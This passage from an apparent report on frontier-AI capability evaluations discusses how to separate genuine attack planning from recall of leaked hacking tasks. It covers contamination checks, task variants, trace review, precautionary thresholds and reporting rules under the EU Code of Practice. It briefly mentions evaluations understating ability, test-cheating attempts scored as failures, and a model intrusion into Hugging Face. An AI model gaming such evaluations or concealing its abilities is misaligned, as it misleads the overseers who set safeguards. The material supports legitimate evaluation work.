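The planning figure is higher than the recall figure because the evaluators had removed the variants' easy ways to get a flag, so the model had to attack more often. A model that can plan these attacks can also meet the easier threshold, so the variants count as evidence for both thresholds.

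Both figures are above half, but both ranges extend below it. The ranges describe how the model would do on similar tasks, not its score on these 40. NIST's *New Report* warns that common benchmark analyses can conflate different notions of performance. If the evaluator starts with no view about the success rate, the chance that the rate is above half is about 89% for the variants and 73% for the original tasks.

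### Why subtracting suspect successes fails

A cautious evaluator might remove every suspicious success. Of the 30 successes, five were on leaked tasks, nine were on tasks whose variants the model failed, and eight had no real attack in the trace. Removing these leaves eight successes, a success rate of 20%.

This calculation counts some successes more than once. Suppose six tasks are on only one of the three lists, five are on two, and two are on all three. The lists then have 22 entries but only 13 different tasks, so 17 successes remain instead of 8.

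The score of 17 is too low because it counts all 13 suspect successes as failures. The model solved the variants of four of those tasks, so it could do them without the old plan. It also solved three variants whose originals it had failed. Adding these seven tasks raises the total to 24.

A score of 17 out of 40 is also not a safe lower bound on ability. Some of the remaining successes may be lucky, and the contamination search and the variants may both have missed some recall. That score is compatible with a success rate as low as 29% on similar tasks.

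The score can also be too low because of failures unrelated to ability. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) separate these "spurious" failures from real ones. Evaluators can fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They should try to reduce real failures on development tasks, but leave uncorrected any that remain in the final test. If a broken tool caused three of the model's ten original failures, subtracting suspect successes would make the underestimate worse. Subtracting them isn't a cautious choice, because it would make a dangerous model look safer.

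### What each method can support

| Method | Access | Cost | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching training data | Training data | Low for exact text, high for search by meaning | The model could have recalled this task | Exact copies are unlikely | No match means the model planned |
| Signs of contamination in outputs | Answers or token probabilities | Low | The model has probably seen this test or similar material | Very little | The strength of the sign shows how much leaked |
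| Variant test | Answers | Moderate, mostly for writing tasks | A drop suggests the original score was too high | The kind of recall that the change defeats doesn't explain the score | The whole drop is recall |
| Path-finding on new graphs | Answers | Low | The model can plan from a complete map | Little, unless it also fails with written reasoning and tools | Success means it can plan an attack |
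| Retraining without examples | Training data and means to retrain | Very high for a frontier model | The ability depends on those examples | It doesn't depend on those examples alone | A small effect rules out recall |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | High | Recall is likely if this task's solution ranks far above the rest | Very little | The top document is the source of the answer |
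| Reading traces | Full traces | Low to moderate, with people checking decisive cases | The agent carried out the attack | The agent may have got the answer some other way | A real attack must have been planned |
| Studying internals | Weights | High, with specialist skills | A later goal influenced an earlier choice | Almost nothing | No visible plan means no plan |

An outside evaluator with a week and no access to the weights should probably spend most of that time on variants and traces, because they test what the model can do on the kind of task the threshold concerns. A developer can also search the training data. The more resource-intensive methods make most sense when a finding depends on a few successes that nobody can explain.

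### When results conflict

When two results disagree, the evaluator should check whether the tests measured the same thing. That check resolved the apparent conflict between the protocol-writing and laboratory trials.

Suppose the search had found 30 of the 40 hacking tasks in the training data, but the model solved 30 originals and 30 variants. The model could have recalled solutions to the originals, but its score on the variants suggests it didn't need to. If the variants were equally hard and couldn't be solved with the old plans, the evaluators should rely on that score. If the model solved only the original in six pairs and only the variant in six others, the 95% range for the change in score would run from a 17-point drop to a 17-point rise. That uncertainty hardly matters here, because 30 of 40 on the variants is above the pass mark. But if the evaluators had only renamed the machines,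 they still wouldn't know whether the model could plan.

A different conflict arises when a model finds long routes through new graphs but fails realistic attacks. The failed traces may show what it needs besides the ability to trace a complete map:

- If refusals or broken tools stopped the model, the evaluator should fix them and run the test again.
- If it lacked background knowledge, the evaluator should supply the relevant documents, as an attacker could, and count any success that follows.
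- If it explored badly or gave up early, the evaluator should try better agent software and a larger budget.

If the model still fails after all this, it probably hasn't reached the threshold. But the evaluator should plan to retest it soon, because the graph result suggests that better tools might be enough for it to succeed.

A model's traces can also appear to show planning while its scores drop sharply on task variants. In that case the model is probably carrying out remembered attacks, which can meet the recall threshold but not the planning one.

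Counting how many methods point each way is a poor way to settle these conflicts, because several methods can miss the same thing. For example, a text search and an influence ranking may both miss an obscure write-up, and the trace will look like an ordinary attack. The evaluator then has three results that point to planning, all wrong for the same reason. A single success on a network that nobody had solved before would be better evidence of planning than all three.

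### Choosing a default

A developer that has to decide while the evidence is still unclear can treat the threshold as crossed until someone shows otherwise, or as not crossed until someone proves that the model can plan.

The best argument for treating the threshold as crossed is that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. A developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later, but it can't undo a catastrophic attack or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Evaluations also tend to understate ability in ways that are hard to detect. Evaluators may have a week with a model, while attackers have months, many more attempts, and eventually better tools. If the finding required proof of planning, a dangerous model could pass every time, because no current method can provide that proof for a long real-world project.

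The best argument for requiring proof is that restrictions also cause harm, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Without such models, defenders could be worse off against attackers who use other models. Also, if every new model crosses the threshold by default, the threshold no longer helps identify which models need the strictest safeguards, and developers have less reason to pay for careful tests.

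A simple calculation helps compare these arguments. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm from wrongly leaving it without safeguards, and C the cost of wrongly restricting it. Treating the threshold as crossed is better on average when

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above about 5%, and if the two are equal, whenever p is above 50%. In the invented case, p is about 89% for the planning threshold, if the pass mark is a good measure of danger, so the developer should add safeguards under either assumption. But a rule that required the whole 95% range to be above half would clear the model for release, because the range starts at 45%, even though the model has probably crossed the threshold.

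Nobody knows L or C precisely, but the calculation is still useful because C depends on the restriction. It is much lower for monitoring risky requests or limiting some functions to vetted users than for withholding a model from everyone. It therefore seems reasonable to treat an unclear threshold as crossed when deciding whether to add targeted safeguards, and to ask for stronger evidence before denying the model to defenders as well. The case for caution is much stronger for open weights, because a developer can't add these safeguards later.

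The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leans toward caution. Companies that sign it may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as under-elicitation. The Code recognizes the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, but it doesn't say that an unclear test result must count as crossing a threshold.

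### What developers have to report

Under the European Commission's Code, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must describe the tests and how the developer scored them, elicited the model's abilities and compared the model with people. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools the model will probably have in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later.

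The Code has much less on contamination. Its glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a result is valid, but the report isn't required to include a contamination check. A developer could probably comply without disclosing how many test tasks were in the training data. The Code does require developers to give evaluation teams, including outside ones, relevant information about training data where appropriate, which an outside team could use to run its own check.

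Voluntary guidance has a similar gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers should say which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before testing. They should give the model version, prompts, tools, computing limits, number of runs and uncertainty. The summary checklist has no item on contamination. The criteria also cover only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough.

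*Best Practice* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, covers contamination more directly. It recommends considering contamination when choosing a test, keeping questions or answers private, and recording every change made during elicitation, along with the reason for it and its effect. It covers automated tests and leaves agent evaluations, which matter most for planning, largely to other guidance.

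The Network also suggests using 70–80% of a test's items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With the 40 hacking tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the finding. Six successes out of ten would give a 95% range of 31% to 83%, which is almost useless for a threshold finding. The Network notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. When a test is small, it makes sense to tune on other tasks, as the invented developer did.

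*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends withholding part of every test from publication and comparing scores on the public and private parts. It warns that withholding a small part may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training data. Evaluators should also disclose their ties to the developer.

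NIST recommends discarding test attempts that involve cheating if they are rare and scoring them as failures if they are common. It also encourages evaluators to share traces, or at least their settings and review methods. Public traces from SWE-bench helped outsiders work out how much a loophole in the test had affected its leaderboard.

### What a published finding should contain

An outsider should be able to repeat the calculation in the invented case and see where a different judgment would change the result. For that, a published finding needs:

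1. The exact threshold, the people or systems it concerns, and whether recall can meet it.
2. The results that would have counted as crossing it or falling short, and when the developer chose them.
3. The model versions tested, the safeguards that were active and the number of refusals.
4. The number of tasks, where they came from, when they became public and at least one example.
5. The training data searched, including post-training data, the search method and cutoff, and the scores with and without flagged tasks.
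6. What each variant changed, how the evaluators matched its difficulty, and how many pairs the model solved in both versions, only one or neither.
7. The prompts, tools, web access, attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning data, with scores before and after each major change.
8. How the evaluators reviewed traces and how often people agreed with automated reviewers, with a random sample of traces and the ones that decided the finding.
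9. A table with one row per task that shows the original result, the variant result, any sign of contamination and the trace label, so that readers can see which doubts overlap.
10. Uncertainty ranges, conflicting results and any disagreement among the evaluators.
11. The default the developer used where the evidence was unclear, and what new result would reverse the decision.
12. What the developer withheld for safety, and which independent body saw it and confirmed the conclusions.
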